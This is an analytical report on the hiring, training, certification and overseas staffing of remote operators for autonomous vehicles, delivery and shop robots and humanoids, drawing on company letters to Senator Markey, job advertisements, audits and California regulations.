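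Skill in controlling movement matters most in direct teleoperation and remote driving, where a slip can move the machine before anything corrects it. In remote assistance, judgement matters most when the operator says what something means or permits a restriction to be set aside. It matters least for safety when the operator checks whether a cabin is clean or proposes a path that the sensors can see well. Waymo's letter places path suggestions at the complex end of its agents' work. Suggesting a path is probably harder than answering yes or no, but the car is better able to catch a bad path than a wrong answer about a school bus. A certification scheme based on risk would therefore set the stricter test for the question about the bus.

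## Hiring, training and overseas staffing in robotaxi and driverless truck firms

Seven companies' replies to Senator Markey, dated between 17 February and 26 March 2026, are the most detailed public account of how these companies hire and train remote operators, though the information is almost entirely self-reported. Only Waymo's reply describes a separate test for each kind of request. Tesla and May Mobility describe tests that clear an operator for live work in general, while Nuro says little more than that it has "structured qualification programs".

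Markey asked about training, qualifications, monitoring and hours per shift. He did not ask how long training lasts, so a company that left out the length was not refusing to answer. Motional, Nuro and Zoox also left out hours per shift, which he had asked about. In the tables, "undisclosed" means that the information is in neither the company's letter nor the follow-up answers that Markey's office published.

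### Who the companies hire

| Company | Entry requirements | Shifts | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US driving licence, five years' driving history, clean record, drug and alcohol screening | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | US licence, criminal and driving checks, experience of remote operations | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks | Ann Arbor, Michigan |
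| Motional | Background check; nearly all agents hold a US licence | Undisclosed | Las Vegas, Nevada |
| Nuro | US licence, clean driving record, regular drug tests | Undisclosed | United States; cities undisclosed |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years, clean record, criminal check, drug test | 7.5 hours of active work plus breaks, at most five days running | Austin, Texas; Palo Alto, California |
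| Waymo | US or Philippine licence, five years' clean record, criminal check, drug test, colour-vision and spatial tests | About 9 hours, day or night | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines |
| Zoox | Driving licence, driving and background checks, drug screening, computer and communication skills | Undisclosed | United States; cities undisclosed |

Most of these requirements sensibly screen out people who have driven badly or might turn up impaired. But a clean five-year driving record is weak evidence that someone can make sense of an unfamiliar junction from camera images. Waymo's assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition come closest to testing that ability. May Mobility says in its letter that it requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers people who have also worked with autonomous vehicles and hold a related degree. The company can probably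 be this selective because it employs only "a relatively small number" of agents. A company that needed hundreds might struggle to find enough people with this background because the occupation is so new.

Motional told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that a limited number of its agents have no driving licence because a physical disability prevented them from getting one. The exception seems reasonable, since someone who can't physically drive may still be very good at judging whether a lane is closed.

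Working hours affect both fatigue and the situations an operator sees. Aurora's specialists work seven 12-hour shifts every two weeks, an average of 42 hours a week including breaks. The company trains them to manage fatigue, gives them time off when they report it, and requires them to leave their workstations during breaks. May Mobility schedules just under seven hours of active work a day, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Its shifts all fall between 7:45 a.m. and 6 p.m., so its agents probably get little practice with dark streets except in winter.

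### What training consists of

| Company | Stages | Stated length | Test before live work | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted and hands-on practice | Undisclosed | Skill assessments; format undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| May Mobility | Bootcamp, simulations, supervised work on private and then public roads | "Multi-day" bootcamp; total undisclosed | Knowledge and simulation tests, scored to a standard rubric | After a poorly handled session; any schedule undisclosed |
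| Motional | Classroom, closed course, on-the-job training, over-the-shoulder supervision | About 60 days | Undisclosed | "Regular and ongoing"; interval undisclosed |
| Nuro | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Tesla | Classroom, behind-the-wheel training, simulated real cases | Undisclosed | Evaluation by a team lead, repeated after the simulations | Coaching when an audit finds a gap; any schedule undisclosed |
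| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulation, supervised live work | Undisclosed | A separate test for each kind of request | Every six months, and after mistakes |
| Zoox | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | When tools change or the service area grows |

Motional's figure of 60 days could mean calendar days or working days. A trainee who works five eight-hour days a week would get about 340 hours of training in 60 calendar days, or 480 hours over twelve weeks if the figure means working days. Neither total shows how much time trainees spend on real requests, which is the part most likely to build takeover expertise. Motional's vehicles usually carry a person who supervises the driving, so its trainees can probably practise on live requests at less risk than trainees whose vehicles are empty.

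May Mobility's full training course could be shorter or longer than Motional's 60 days. The bootcamp is only the first part. Trainees then work through simulations and must pass the tests before they handle a real vehicle under supervision, first away from public roads and then on them.

Tesla has good reason to include behind-the-wheel training, because its operators may have to drive a car remotely. But Tesla doesn't say in its letter whether this training happens in an ordinary car or at a remote driving station, which matters because ordinary driving is poor preparation for remote driving.

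In its answer on qualifications, Aurora also describes an apprenticeship scheme it launched with On the Road Garage, a workforce development group in Dallas. The scheme covers diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair, but nothing in the description suggests that it teaches anyone to answer a truck's request for help.

The companies differ most in how they treat an operator's mistakes. Waymo decertifies the agent until they have retrained. May Mobility rebuilds the event as a simulation, counsels the agent individually and dismisses agents who don't improve. Aurora investigates the cause of the error and may change its tools or procedures. If a badly worded question would mislead most people, retraining one person does little good and Aurora's method is better. May Mobility's method could let every agent practise on a case that one agent got wrong, but the company does not say whether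 it uses the simulations that way.

### Certification at Waymo

According to Waymo's letter, new agents attend lectures on how the driving software works and what it can do, then watch experienced operators, and then take knowledge tests and practice in simulations. Because the simulations replay real events, an instructor can compare a trainee's answer with what the recording later shows. Replay works well for questions such as whether a lane is closed, but less well for proposed paths, because a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had gone a different way.

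The trainee next practices hands-on and uses the live tools under supervision, and an experienced instructor evaluates the result. Finally, the trainee takes a certification test for a particular kind of request.

How well a certificate measures an agent's preparation depends on how narrowly Waymo defines each kind of request, and the company hasn't disclosed the number of kinds or the pass marks. If "suggest a path" is a single kind, one certificate may cover parked vans, fallen trees and flooded streets, and an agent could earn it after practising with parked vans but not floods.

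After certification, team leads hold monthly coaching sessions and review a sample of each agent's work. Decertification is instant after a mistake, but only if the company notices it. As an invented example, suppose an agent answers 60 requests a shift over 220 shifts a year and gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. That makes about 13 mistakes a year. If reviewers check 2% of answers at random, they will find one of this agent's mistakes about every four years. A mistake that blocks a street or breaks the law will probably come to light in other ways, but sampling would take years to find less obvious ones.

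All agents also go through recertification training every six months. This may add little to what they learn on shift about common requests, but it could be their only practice with rare ones between real cases. It is therefore important that the training covers every kind of request an agent is certified for, and Waymo has not said whether it does.

Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions and dealings with the police, works entirely in the United States. Its members also arrange towing and collect information for reports to regulators, so some of their experience is administrative. Waymo calls them its most senior agents but gives no minimum length of service for joining. The workforce has grown quickly, so even the longest-serving agents may not have been there very long.

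### What the TÜV SÜD audit covered

TÜV SÜD's review is the only outside check of operator training mentioned in the seven letters. Waymo (2025) announced it in November 2025 together with a second audit, which covered the company's safety case (its structured argument that the vehicles are safe enough to use without a driver).

The auditors examined Waymo's remote assistance training and how the company puts it into practice, and they watched training and daily operations at one facility. They also considered cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counts as remote assistance or remote driving. Waymo reports that the auditors found its policies and practices in line with the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice.

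The audit supports Waymo's claim that its training programme exists and that staff follow it, at least where the auditors looked. Waymo doesn't say whether the facility they visited was in the United States or the Philippines. The location matters because outside vendors help run the Philippine operation, and a visit to Arizona would reveal little about how those vendors supervise people.

The audit also measured Waymo against a standard that developers wrote for themselves. A company can meet that standard and still train people badly if its requirements are too low. Neither of Waymo's descriptions of the audit gives the share of trainees who pass or how long agents stay.

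In an email quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, Koopman says Waymo makes many claims about rigorous practice, but the public has no "ongoing independent oversight" to confirm that daily work matches them. One audit in 2025 can't provide that, particularly while the fleet is growing and new agents keep arriving. Waymo already logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so an outside auditor could check a random sample of answers against the recordings each year and calculate error rates by centre and type of request.

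### The Philippine centres

Waymo didn't tell Markey how many agents it employs in all. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each. Leave and training would raise that somewhat, so a rough estimate is at least 300 agents, about half of them in the Philippines.

Agents in the Philippines do more than half of the ordinary work, because the American half of the workforce includes the whole Event Response Team. If 30 of 300 agents were on that team, for example, the remaining 270 would be 120 Americans and 150 Filipinos, so about 56% of the ordinary staff would be in the Philippines.

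Vendors oversee these agents under what Waymo calls its direct supervision. Supervisors help agents in real time and check the quality of their work together with Waymo's programme managers. The letter does not name the vendors or describe the agents' contracts. How much a vendor pays its agents and how well it retains them may affect the quality of the work as much as Waymo's training does. Aurora and Tesla, by contrast, stress that their operators are employees, and Aurora's can receive bonuses and shares in the company.

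Waymo requires its Filipino agents to have upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale), which should be enough to read a question and choose an answer. Talking to a frightened passenger or a police officer after a crash requires better English, but the Event Response Team handles that work.

#### Licences and local knowledge

Markey's office argues that a foreign licence can't substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents on local road rules and requires every agent to hold a licence and pass the company's own tests.

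Waymo has the stronger argument about written rules. An American driving test covers one state's rules, and companies already use operators in one state to help cars in another. The agent who misjudged the school bus in Austin was in Michigan, and Tesla's centre in Palo Alto provides backup for its service in Austin. Agents like these also have to learn some local rules through training. A good test of those rules would be more useful than a licence from another state or country.

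Markey's objection is stronger about recognition. An American driver has seen many school buses and has some sense of when one is about to stop. Someone who grew up where drivers needn't stop for school buses can memorize the rule quickly but may take longer to notice on a grainy video that a bus is about to stop. The same problem could arise with temporary road signs or a construction worker's gestures. Waymo could use recorded events to teach much of this if it chose enough examples from each city. It could also compare error rates between its American and Philippine centres for the same kinds of request, which would be far better evidence than either side has offered.

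#### Delay

Markey's office calls overseas assistance risky partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel. It points out that Waymo's median one-way latency is 250 milliseconds from abroad, two-thirds longer than from its American centres. Waymo replies that distance through the network matters more than physical distance, and that its centres in Arizona and Michigan have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart.

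The figures that other companies gave Markey's office partly support Waymo's point. Information from Motional's vehicles takes about 300 milliseconds to reach its agents in Las Vegas, and information sent back takes 80. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. May Mobility's delay averages 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500, and Zoox's can reach 333. An operator in the United States may therefore see an older picture than one in the Philippines.

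The extra 100 milliseconds of delay from abroad is also short compared with the seconds an agent spends on a request. A car at 35 mph travels about 1.6 metres in 100 milliseconds, which could matter to someone steering it but makes almost no difference to an agent judging whether a stopped car's lane is closed. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The worst delay at the Philippine centres would be more useful to know, since a picture several seconds old could mislead anyone, but Waymo gave only medians.

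Markey's office raises a separate concern about security, because a centre abroad may be subject to foreign law. Waymo answers that it monitors the company devices its agents use and encrypts the connection to its cars. Those measures protect data in transit, but they don't determine which country's courts would have authority over a vendor's employee.

#### What overseas agents can learn

Waymo's rule of keeping the hardest cases in the United States makes sense as a precaution, but it means that agents in the Philippines, however able, never get live experience of managing a collision or working with police. After five years, such an agent may be excellent at handling lane closures and suggesting paths but still be a beginner at dealing with the aftermath of a crash.

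Overseas agents can still face difficult work under this rule. Waymo excludes them from "the most complex emergent tasks", but doesn't count path suggestions among those tasks in its letter. Overseas agents may also be the first to see an emergency that a car has mistaken for an ordinary obstacle, so they have to recognize emergencies quickly even though they will never manage them. Simulations based on the Event Response Team's cases would be a good way to teach this skill.

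Time zones may further narrow the experience of Waymo's agents in the Philippines. One of Waymo's example shifts runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., which is noon to 9 p.m. in the Philippines if those are Arizona hours. Waymo has not said how it divides the hours, but if it gives American nights to Filipino agents so that fewer people have to work overnight, those agents would see plenty of night-time roadworks and very few school buses. Rotating shifts would easily correct this.

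The division of work also limits who can join the senior team. With the hypothetical team of 30 above, Waymo could recruit from 120 ordinary agents in the United States, instead of 270 worldwide. More than half of its ordinary agents could never be promoted to the senior job, however much experience they gained. If many of the US agents left early, Waymo might have to promote people with less experience than the agents in the Philippines it had ruled out. Experienced Filipino agents can still become valuable trainers and supervisors. Specialization also gives them a lot of practice at the requests they handle, so they may well be as good as anyone at the company at routine work.

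### Rules and standards on training

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance at these companies. Zoox is the only partial exception. The federal road safety regulator has exempted its unusual vehicles from some requirements, and Zoox's letter says the exemption allows remote guidance if the company meets conditions on training and reporting.

The 2023 best practice, which also defines remote assistance, fills some of the gap with guidance on how to train assistants and how they should respond to vehicles' requests for help. Aurora says that it conforms to the document, and Zoox says that its training follows the recommendations of SAE, the engineering society whose affiliate runs the consortium. The guidance is voluntary, though, and none of the letters specifies what it requires in training hours or test scores.

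California has gone furthest in legally requiring training. Its earlier testing regulations required it, and Zoox cited that requirement to Markey in March 2026. The 28 April update sets licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others.

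A company that wants to test or deploy driverless vehicles in California must also submit a safety case. Under the text that the California DMV adopted, the safety case must describe the training process for remote operators, the conditions that trigger a request and the response times. It must also state the average and maximum latency and describe the testing that shows operations can cope with it. The department may consult outside experts when it reviews the application. This part of the rules sets no minimum length for the training, so a short course could satisfy it if the reviewers accepted the company's reasoning. The department should still receive details that several companies withheld from a senator, including worst-case delays.

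Operators must also learn the update's other rules, which require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. For heavy trucks, a remote operator must follow directions from police or traffic staff at a detour, and may not choose another route using only Google Maps or a similar program, because these do not show where a truck of that size may legally go. A robotaxi agent who moved to a trucking company would therefore need new training even if the screens looked familiar.

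In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that companies objected to the definitions of remote assistant and remote driver it had proposed for these rules because they did not match industry standards. The department then rewrote both to follow SAE's terminology. Common definitions make companies easier to compare, but these also incorporate the industry's view that a person who tells a car what it is looking at is advising it, not driving it, which Koopman disputes.

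The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a state bill that would go further by adding requirements for remote assistants and local incident technicians, backed by civil penalties. The committee scheduled the bill for a hearing on 21 April 2026, a week before the department's new regulations took effect.

Along with his findings, Markey called for federal safety officials to investigate the companies, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on 31 March. His office said he would "soon" introduce legislation on where operators work, their qualifications, latency and reporting, but he does not appear to have done so. The promised bill is separate from his AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced on 29 January, before he had written to the companies.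 That earlier bill would require developers to report their mileage, unplanned stops and certain injuries. These reports might show how often vehicles get stuck, but the bill's announcement does not mention the remote operators who help them.

A federal rule requiring every remote operator to work in the United States would affect Waymo far more than the other six companies, because Waymo would have to replace about half of its agents. The replacements might hold the right licences and know American roads well, but they would all start with no experience in the job.

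## Hiring, training and overseas staffing in delivery, shop and humanoid robot firms

Senator Markey questioned only developers of self-driving vehicles, so there are no comparable letters from the companies that run delivery robots, shop robots and humanoids. Most public information about their operators comes from job advertisements, press reports and one interview study. Advertisements are good evidence of whom a company wants to hire and on what terms, but much weaker evidence of how well prepared new staff are when they first help a real robot. Of the employers compared below, only Starship says how long its training lasts.

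### Delivery robots

Starship Technologies runs small wheeled robots that deliver food and groceries on campuses and in neighbourhoods. New operators get five nine-hour days of training, according to its advertisement *Remote Assistance Specialist*, for jobs starting in Tallinn, Estonia, in January 2026. That is 45 hours, compared with roughly 340 or more at Motional. A shorter course makes sense because Starship's robots are far lighter and slower than cars, but its operators still have to help with traffic, and the company says its fleet makes more than 140,000 road crossings a day. After the training week, new staff can choose their own shifts. The advertisement mentions no test or period of supervised work, although Starship may have both.

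Operators work through GoWorkaBit, a platform for flexible jobs, without an employment contract. They come into the office for shifts of six to ten hours and work 25 to 40 hours a week. That is 1,300 to 2,080 hours over 52 weeks, so two people with the same tenure could have had very different amounts of practice. In an earlier version of *Remote Assistance Specialist*, Starship Technologies told applicants that summer is quiet and that the busy season starts again in September. Someone who joined in May might therefore get much less practice in the first few months than someone who joined in the autumn.

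Starship describes its remote operator job as entry-level. It asks for basic computer skills, quick reactions and the ability to tell red from green. An earlier job listing also required an EU driving licence, and applicants went through an interview and a case study. By January 2026 the licence was only an advantage. The case study could be the better screen if it asks applicants to interpret a street scene, but Starship doesn't describe what it involves.

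Much of the work happens at night. Starship Technologies' *Robot Operator (night shifts)*, an older advertisement, asked for at least three night shifts a week, probably to serve American customers, since 6 p.m. in New York is 1 a.m. in Tallinn. Operators who help robots at American dinner time are therefore working when most people are least alert. The company also runs robots in Britain, where traffic drives on the left. If the same operators cover both Britain and the United States, 45 hours is not long to learn both sets of traffic habits along with the software.

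In 2018 Starship employed 100 remote operators, and its robots could cross a road on their own only half the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018). Starship now calls its robots 99% autonomous but doesn't define the figure. The operators of 2018 must have had constant practice at crossings, but newcomers may get much less, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

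Coco, which delivers restaurant food in several American cities and in Helsinki, began with people steering its robots throughout. Marketplace (2023) described Coco's pilots as employees who worked from home with Xbox controllers. Co-founder Zach Rash said the company liked people who were good at video games. In an old advertisement, *Robot Pilot*, Coco promised that pilots could start delivering after "a brief training".

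By mid-2026 Coco was using outsourcing companies. Its job advertisement, *Head of Service Operations*, was for one executive to run both customer support and the pilots, around the clock and through outside partners. Coco expects to have hundreds of pilots at sites around the world. The executive is responsible for how the partners assess, train and certify them, so the arrangements are probably more formal than in the early days. Combining pilots with customer support suggests that Coco manages the work much like a call centre.

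Coco says its teleoperators watch over every drive from pickup to drop-off. This requires long spells of attention, but when a robot stops, its teleoperator already knows about the roadworks it passed or the child who has been chasing it, and doesn't have to work out what happened, as someone who waits for requests would.

Serve Robotics, another American delivery robot company, warns investors about "any errors caused by human supervisors" and about its reliance on outside service providers. Companies write such warnings to cover anything that could go wrong, so this one is not evidence that Serve's supervisors make many mistakes.

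### What TaskUs claims

TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplies remote pilots, has published two case studies about delivery robot work. Both are marketing material, and TaskUs doesn't name a client in either.

TaskUs says in *Saving Dinner from the Last-Mile Robot Delivery Chaos* that its client's earlier outsourcing partner had chronic absenteeism and staff who avoided work. Robots stood at junctions until someone took over. New operators had to learn from dense manuals written by engineers for engineers. TaskUs says it turned these into short lessons with videos of real American streets, so that operators elsewhere could picture where the robots were. The client then adopted the lessons for all its outsourcing partners. If this is true, a leading delivery robot company had been running its fleet without a usable common training course.

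TaskUs also says that it first hired video gamers, then switched to people with a lot of driving experience, which made "an immediate difference". This contradicts Coco's preference in 2023. Either could be right for part of the job, since a gamer may be better at steering around a bin with a controller, while a driver is more likely to notice that a turning car is not going to stop. In *Scaling the Human Workforce Behind Autonomous Delivery*, TaskUs says it looked for quick decision-making and technical skill, and replaced static training with hands-on labs and live coaching. It doesn't say how long the training lasted in either case study.

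In the first case study, TaskUs reports that 95% of its supervisors were on duty on average, against a target of 87.5%, that late deliveries fell by more than four minutes, and that robots travelled 6% faster month over month. TaskUs changed training, hiring and management in the same programme, so these figures don't show whether drivers make better pilots than gamers. Better attendance alone would speed up deliveries, because the robots would spend less time waiting for help. TaskUs also claims a "perfect 0% accident rate" without saying how far the robots travelled or what counts as an accident. Its training had "94% completion throughput", which seems to mean that most trainees finished, but this doesn't measure how well they handled a robot afterwards.

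### The Haifa interviews

*Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study led from the University of Haifa, is a better source on how companies organise this work. The researchers interviewed 15 people from delivery robot and remote operation companies in five countries, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They chose interviewees for a range of viewpoints, and many came from fairly young start-ups. Two researchers coded the first transcripts separately and resolved their differences before dividing up the rest. They found no substantially new themes in the later transcripts.

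This method is good for identifying kinds of problem, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may miss the perspectives of control centre staff. Companies also kept some details confidential, including the scripts operators follow.

The interviewees described three kinds of remote work: monitoring, remote assistance and direct teleoperation, which the study calls "tele-driving". Assistance can be as simple as telling a waiting robot to go. An operator may also mark a destination on a map or draw a path for the robot. When none of this works, a field team goes out to pick up a fallen robot or replace a flat battery.

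Besides steering around obstacles, operators stepped in because of lost connections, broken pavements, snow, jammed lids, complicated junctions and places where the law requires a person to take the robot across the road. People caused many of the problems. Some put a bucket over a robot's head so that it can't see, some place a traffic cone in its way to find out whether it stops, and others crowd around it out of curiosity. An operator may need to talk a passer-by into setting a fallen robot upright, or ask a group of teenagers to let it through. The researchers therefore recommend that companies hire for communication skills or teach them. That seems sensible, and neither driving nor gaming does much to develop these skills.

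Operators often work through a script to deal with technical faults. One interviewee described checking the logs, resetting a camera, restarting the robot's computer and looking at the battery. The interviewee complained that many operators get frustrated and call the field team before they finish. The researchers suggest reasons including inexperience, tiredness from making decisions and unclear scripts, but they had no data to decide among them.

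Operators who call the field team too soon also miss out on practice. Someone who gives up after the second step never finds out whether the third would have worked. The field team might discover that the robot only needed a restart, but the operator won't learn this unless somebody tells them. A company could fix this cheaply by sending each operator the outcome of the visits they requested.

How a company divides the work also affects what its operators learn. Some companies have observers who only watch, operators who intervene and a shift manager above them. Others have one person do everything, and an interviewee gave the example of someone looking after seven robots. The researchers think that separate roles suit large fleets and reduce the load on each person, but may slow decisions down. An observer could spend a year watching robots get into trouble without ever intervening. They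 would probably get better at recognising trouble early, but would still be a beginner at getting a robot out of it.

Screens and controls vary too. One interviewee thought a good driver could work for 12 hours with a good interface, but only four with a slow, awkward one. The researchers would like the industry to adopt a standard interface, with small adjustments for local conditions. This would also let operators use more of their experience when they change employers. At present, an operator who knows where to find the rear camera at one company may have to search for it at another.

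Some companies run their control centres from another country, which saves money but adds delay. The delay matters when an operator has to steer. At four miles an hour, a robot travels only about 18 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, the extra delay Waymo reported for its overseas centres. That could be enough to clip a kerb, but it leaves the operator more room to correct than in a car at road speed. The researchers also worry that operators far away won't know local traffic rules and customs, and suggest virtual training and on-screen guidance.

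The study leaves the right length of training as a question for future research. It therefore provides no standard that Starship could have used to choose five days, or that a critic could use to argue that five days is too short.

### Shop robots run from Manila

Around 60 young people in an office in Manila monitor and control Telexistence's shelf-stocking robots in Japan, according to an October 2025 Rest of World report excerpted by Human Progress. They work for Astro Robotics, whose founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, said the arrangement lets Japan send physical work abroad when it is short of workers and cautious about immigration. The operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, about as much as a call-centre agent, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the same report.

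Astro Robotics requires applicants to have a college degree but no experience, according to its undated advertisement *Robot Operator*. The company welcomes new graduates and counts experience in a technology firm or call centre as an advantage. It also wants effective English and knowledge of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Staff must come to an office in Pasay, in Metro Manila, and accept changing shifts and weekend work. The entry rate is 19,800 pesos, presumably a month, or about $340 at 58 pesos to the dollar. This is a little above the range in the press report. Astro may have raised its pay, or the operators may have told the reporter their pay after deductions.

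These requirements have little to do with the hardest part of the job, which is using a headset to pick up a dropped can with a robot's arm. A degree and a knowledge of spreadsheets don't show that someone can do this, or that they can tolerate virtual reality, which can cause a form of nausea called cybersickness. Astro may test both at interview or during training. It offers paid training and mentoring, but it does not state how long the training lasts or whether it ends with a test.

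Astro hoped to move its staff into technical support, engineering and robotics research, according to Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (December 2023). It said it was training them in virtual reality development. The advertisement offers "rapid career growth", but there are no public figures on how many operators have been promoted.

Promotion would be good for the workers and could persuade capable people to apply. But if the best operator becomes a support engineer after a year, the company keeps that person's knowledge while a less experienced colleague operates the shelf-stocking robots. Astro could limit the loss by having promoted staff train newcomers and handle the most awkward cases.

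Growth has probably also kept average experience low. Astro had just over 30 employees in December 2023. If it had about 60 in October 2025, about half of them had joined in the previous 22 months, or more if anyone had left.

The operators also have reason to doubt that the job will last, because the robots they control collect data used to train software that may one day need no help. A worker who expects this may see little point in becoming very good at rescuing shop robots, particularly at call-centre pay. But remote operation is a growing business, and someone in Manila who can control a robot arm well might soon find other employers who want that skill.

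### Humanoids in laboratories and homes

Humanoid robot companies need remote operators to record training data and to help robots already working in homes or businesses. More is publicly known about data collection, partly because companies are already hiring many people to do it.

In 2024, Tesla advertised for operators to collect data for its Optimus robot. Rogelberg (2024), in *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits*, reported pay of $25.25 to $48 an hour. To operate the suits, applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 inches and 5 feet 11 inches tall and able to walk for more than seven hours a day. These requirements make sense for recording movement but would exclude many people who might be good at helping a stuck robot from a desk.

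A more recent advertisement, Welo Data's *Humanoid Robot Teleoperator* (2026), offered $35 an hour for a full-time job with benefits in Santa Clara, California. Applicants needed a technical degree, basic Python and some experience of building or operating robots. Operators had to stand for several hours wearing equipment and carry up to 50 pounds. They would also repair hardware and label recordings, marking exactly when an action such as a push or a fold begins and ends. The company gave no end date for the job and did not say how long training would last. It posted the advertisement on 11 May for a start on 18 May, so it seems to have wanted people who already had most of the skills.

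At 40 hours a week, Astro's reported monthly pay in Manila works out at about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour, roughly a twentieth of Welo Data's rate. The jobs are not the same and living costs differ greatly, but the gap helps explain why companies want to move the work abroad when they can.

Tutor Intelligence has 100 robots in Watertown, Massachusetts, that record data for factory work. Ten of its operators are in Boston and the rest are in Mexico and the Philippines, according to the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*, from June 2026. The same article reports that China has more than 40 state-owned centres built for this purpose, where hundreds of people on site show robots how to move. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a press report reposted by the University of Georgia, describes workers at IO-AI Tech, a private company near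 Shenzhen, who use headsets, controllers and motion trackers to operate humanoids intended for factories and convenience stores.

Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, uses remote operators to do customers' housework. By early June 2026 it had cleaned an American home with a humanoid whose operator was in Mexico, the Miami Herald reported. Its co-founder, Aron Frishberg, admitted that precise arm and hand movements were very difficult and that things went wrong. The article does not give the operator's pay, contract or training, and one cleaning is very little evidence of how the service would work with many homes and operators.

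Encord, a San Francisco company that records and sells robot training data, planned to open a remote operation centre in Hayward, California, later in 2026. Its co-founder, Ulrik Hansen, said hundreds of operators would learn where the system works and fails. Once those patterns were clear, the company could move the work to cheaper places abroad or to the American Midwest.

Encord would save money this way but might lose some of what its operators had learned. The first group would have to work out how to handle failures that nobody yet understood, while the second would receive a list of known problems with instructions. The list would be enough for many cases, such as a robot that always grips a certain door handle too low. For a new kind of failure, it would help much less than six months spent working out the old ones. Encord could keep some of the original operators to train the new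 group, or bring in the new group before the first one left.

| Employer | Work | Where operators work | Pay or contract | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship Technologies (2026) | Helping delivery robots | Tallinn | No employment contract; 25 to 40 hours a week | Five nine-hour days |
| Coco (2026) | Watching and steering delivery robots | Several sites, countries unstated | Through outsourcing companies | "Brief" in an old advertisement |
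| Astro Robotics (undated) | Watching and helping shop robots | Metro Manila | Full-time; 19,800 pesos to start | Unstated |
| Tesla (2024) | Recording data for humanoids | Unstated | $25.25 to $48 an hour | Unstated |
| Welo Data (2026) | Recording data for humanoids | Santa Clara, California | Full-time; $35 an hour | Unstated |
| Gatsby (2026) | Cleaning homes with a humanoid | Mexico | Unstated | Unstated |

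Humanoid makers may soon need many more operators. 1X has 10,000 preorders for NEO, and Figure aims to build 12,000 robots a year. If 10,000 home robots each needed one hour of remote help a week, the work would occupy 250 full-time operators. Very few people have remotely helped humanoids in homes, so data-collection operators would be obvious candidates for these jobs.

### From recording data to rescuing robots

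Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot at Encord, can spend eight hours a day making a pair of robot arms pour coffee. He uses mechanical controllers to lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Then he empties the mug by hand and starts again, hundreds of times. To vary the task, he moves the mug or changes what is on the counter around it.

Some of this skill should carry over to a rescue. Flores must know how far the arms can reach, how tightly to hold a pot and which grips tend to slip. A new operator might spend weeks learning this and break things in the process. His changes to the counter also help, because they make him adapt the movement instead of repeating it exactly. Flores says the work takes critical thinking.

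But in a recording session, Flores knows where the pot is and what he is about to do with it, because he arranged the scene. In a rescue, the operator may find that the robot has wedged the pot under a shelf and coffee is running towards a laptop. The operator must first work out what the robot is holding and whether letting go would make things worse. One of the Haifa interviewees described the general problem, saying that gaining control of a device "doesn't mean I understand the situation".

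The two jobs also treat mistakes in opposite ways. When Flores spills coffee, he deletes the recording, and more than three mistakes in a row within 15 seconds make the data useless. This is reasonable if the aim is to collect clean examples, but it means his successful recordings include no rescues. He may have poured coffee tens of thousands of times without ever using the robot to clean up a spill or free a trapped arm.

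The operators also differ in what they can see. Flores controls arms that are close by, and he can walk over and reset the scene. Tutor's operators in Mexico and the Philippines work at a distance, so they get more practice at judging depth and grip through a camera. In this respect, their experience is probably better preparation for taking over, even if their tasks are just as repetitive.

Rescue work also requires deciding when to stop, which recording hardly teaches. An Encord pilot who is unsure can try again and delete the attempt if it fails. An operator in a customer's kitchen may have to leave a robot where it is because a child is standing next to it, or refuse to pick up a broken glass. Someone could be very good with the controllers and still make these decisions badly.

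So data collection helps prepare operators to control a robot's arms, but does little to prepare them to work out what has gone wrong. A company that hires someone like Flores for rescues could reasonably shorten his training on moving the arms, but it shouldn't count his years of data collection as rescue experience or let him skip practice with failures.

Companies could narrow the gap by changing how they collect data. An operator could sometimes start with the mug on its side or the arm caught in a drawer, instead of with a tidy counter. The robot's software could also attempt the chore alone, and the operator could take over when it fails. Vineeth Velmurugan, who leads robot learning at Encord, says that data from people controlling robots will help the machines learn to correct their own mistakes. Recordings of good recoveries seem especially useful for that, and making them would give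 operators practice at rescues.

A company could fairly easily test how much ordinary data-collection experience helps with rescues. It could give 20 experienced data-collection operators and 20 newcomers the same short course on rescues, then show both groups staged failures that neither had seen before. It would measure how often they understood what had gone wrong, how often they damaged something, whether they stopped when they should, and how long they took. The experienced group would almost certainly move the arms better. If it was no better at understanding the failures, the company would know that it needed to teach that skill.

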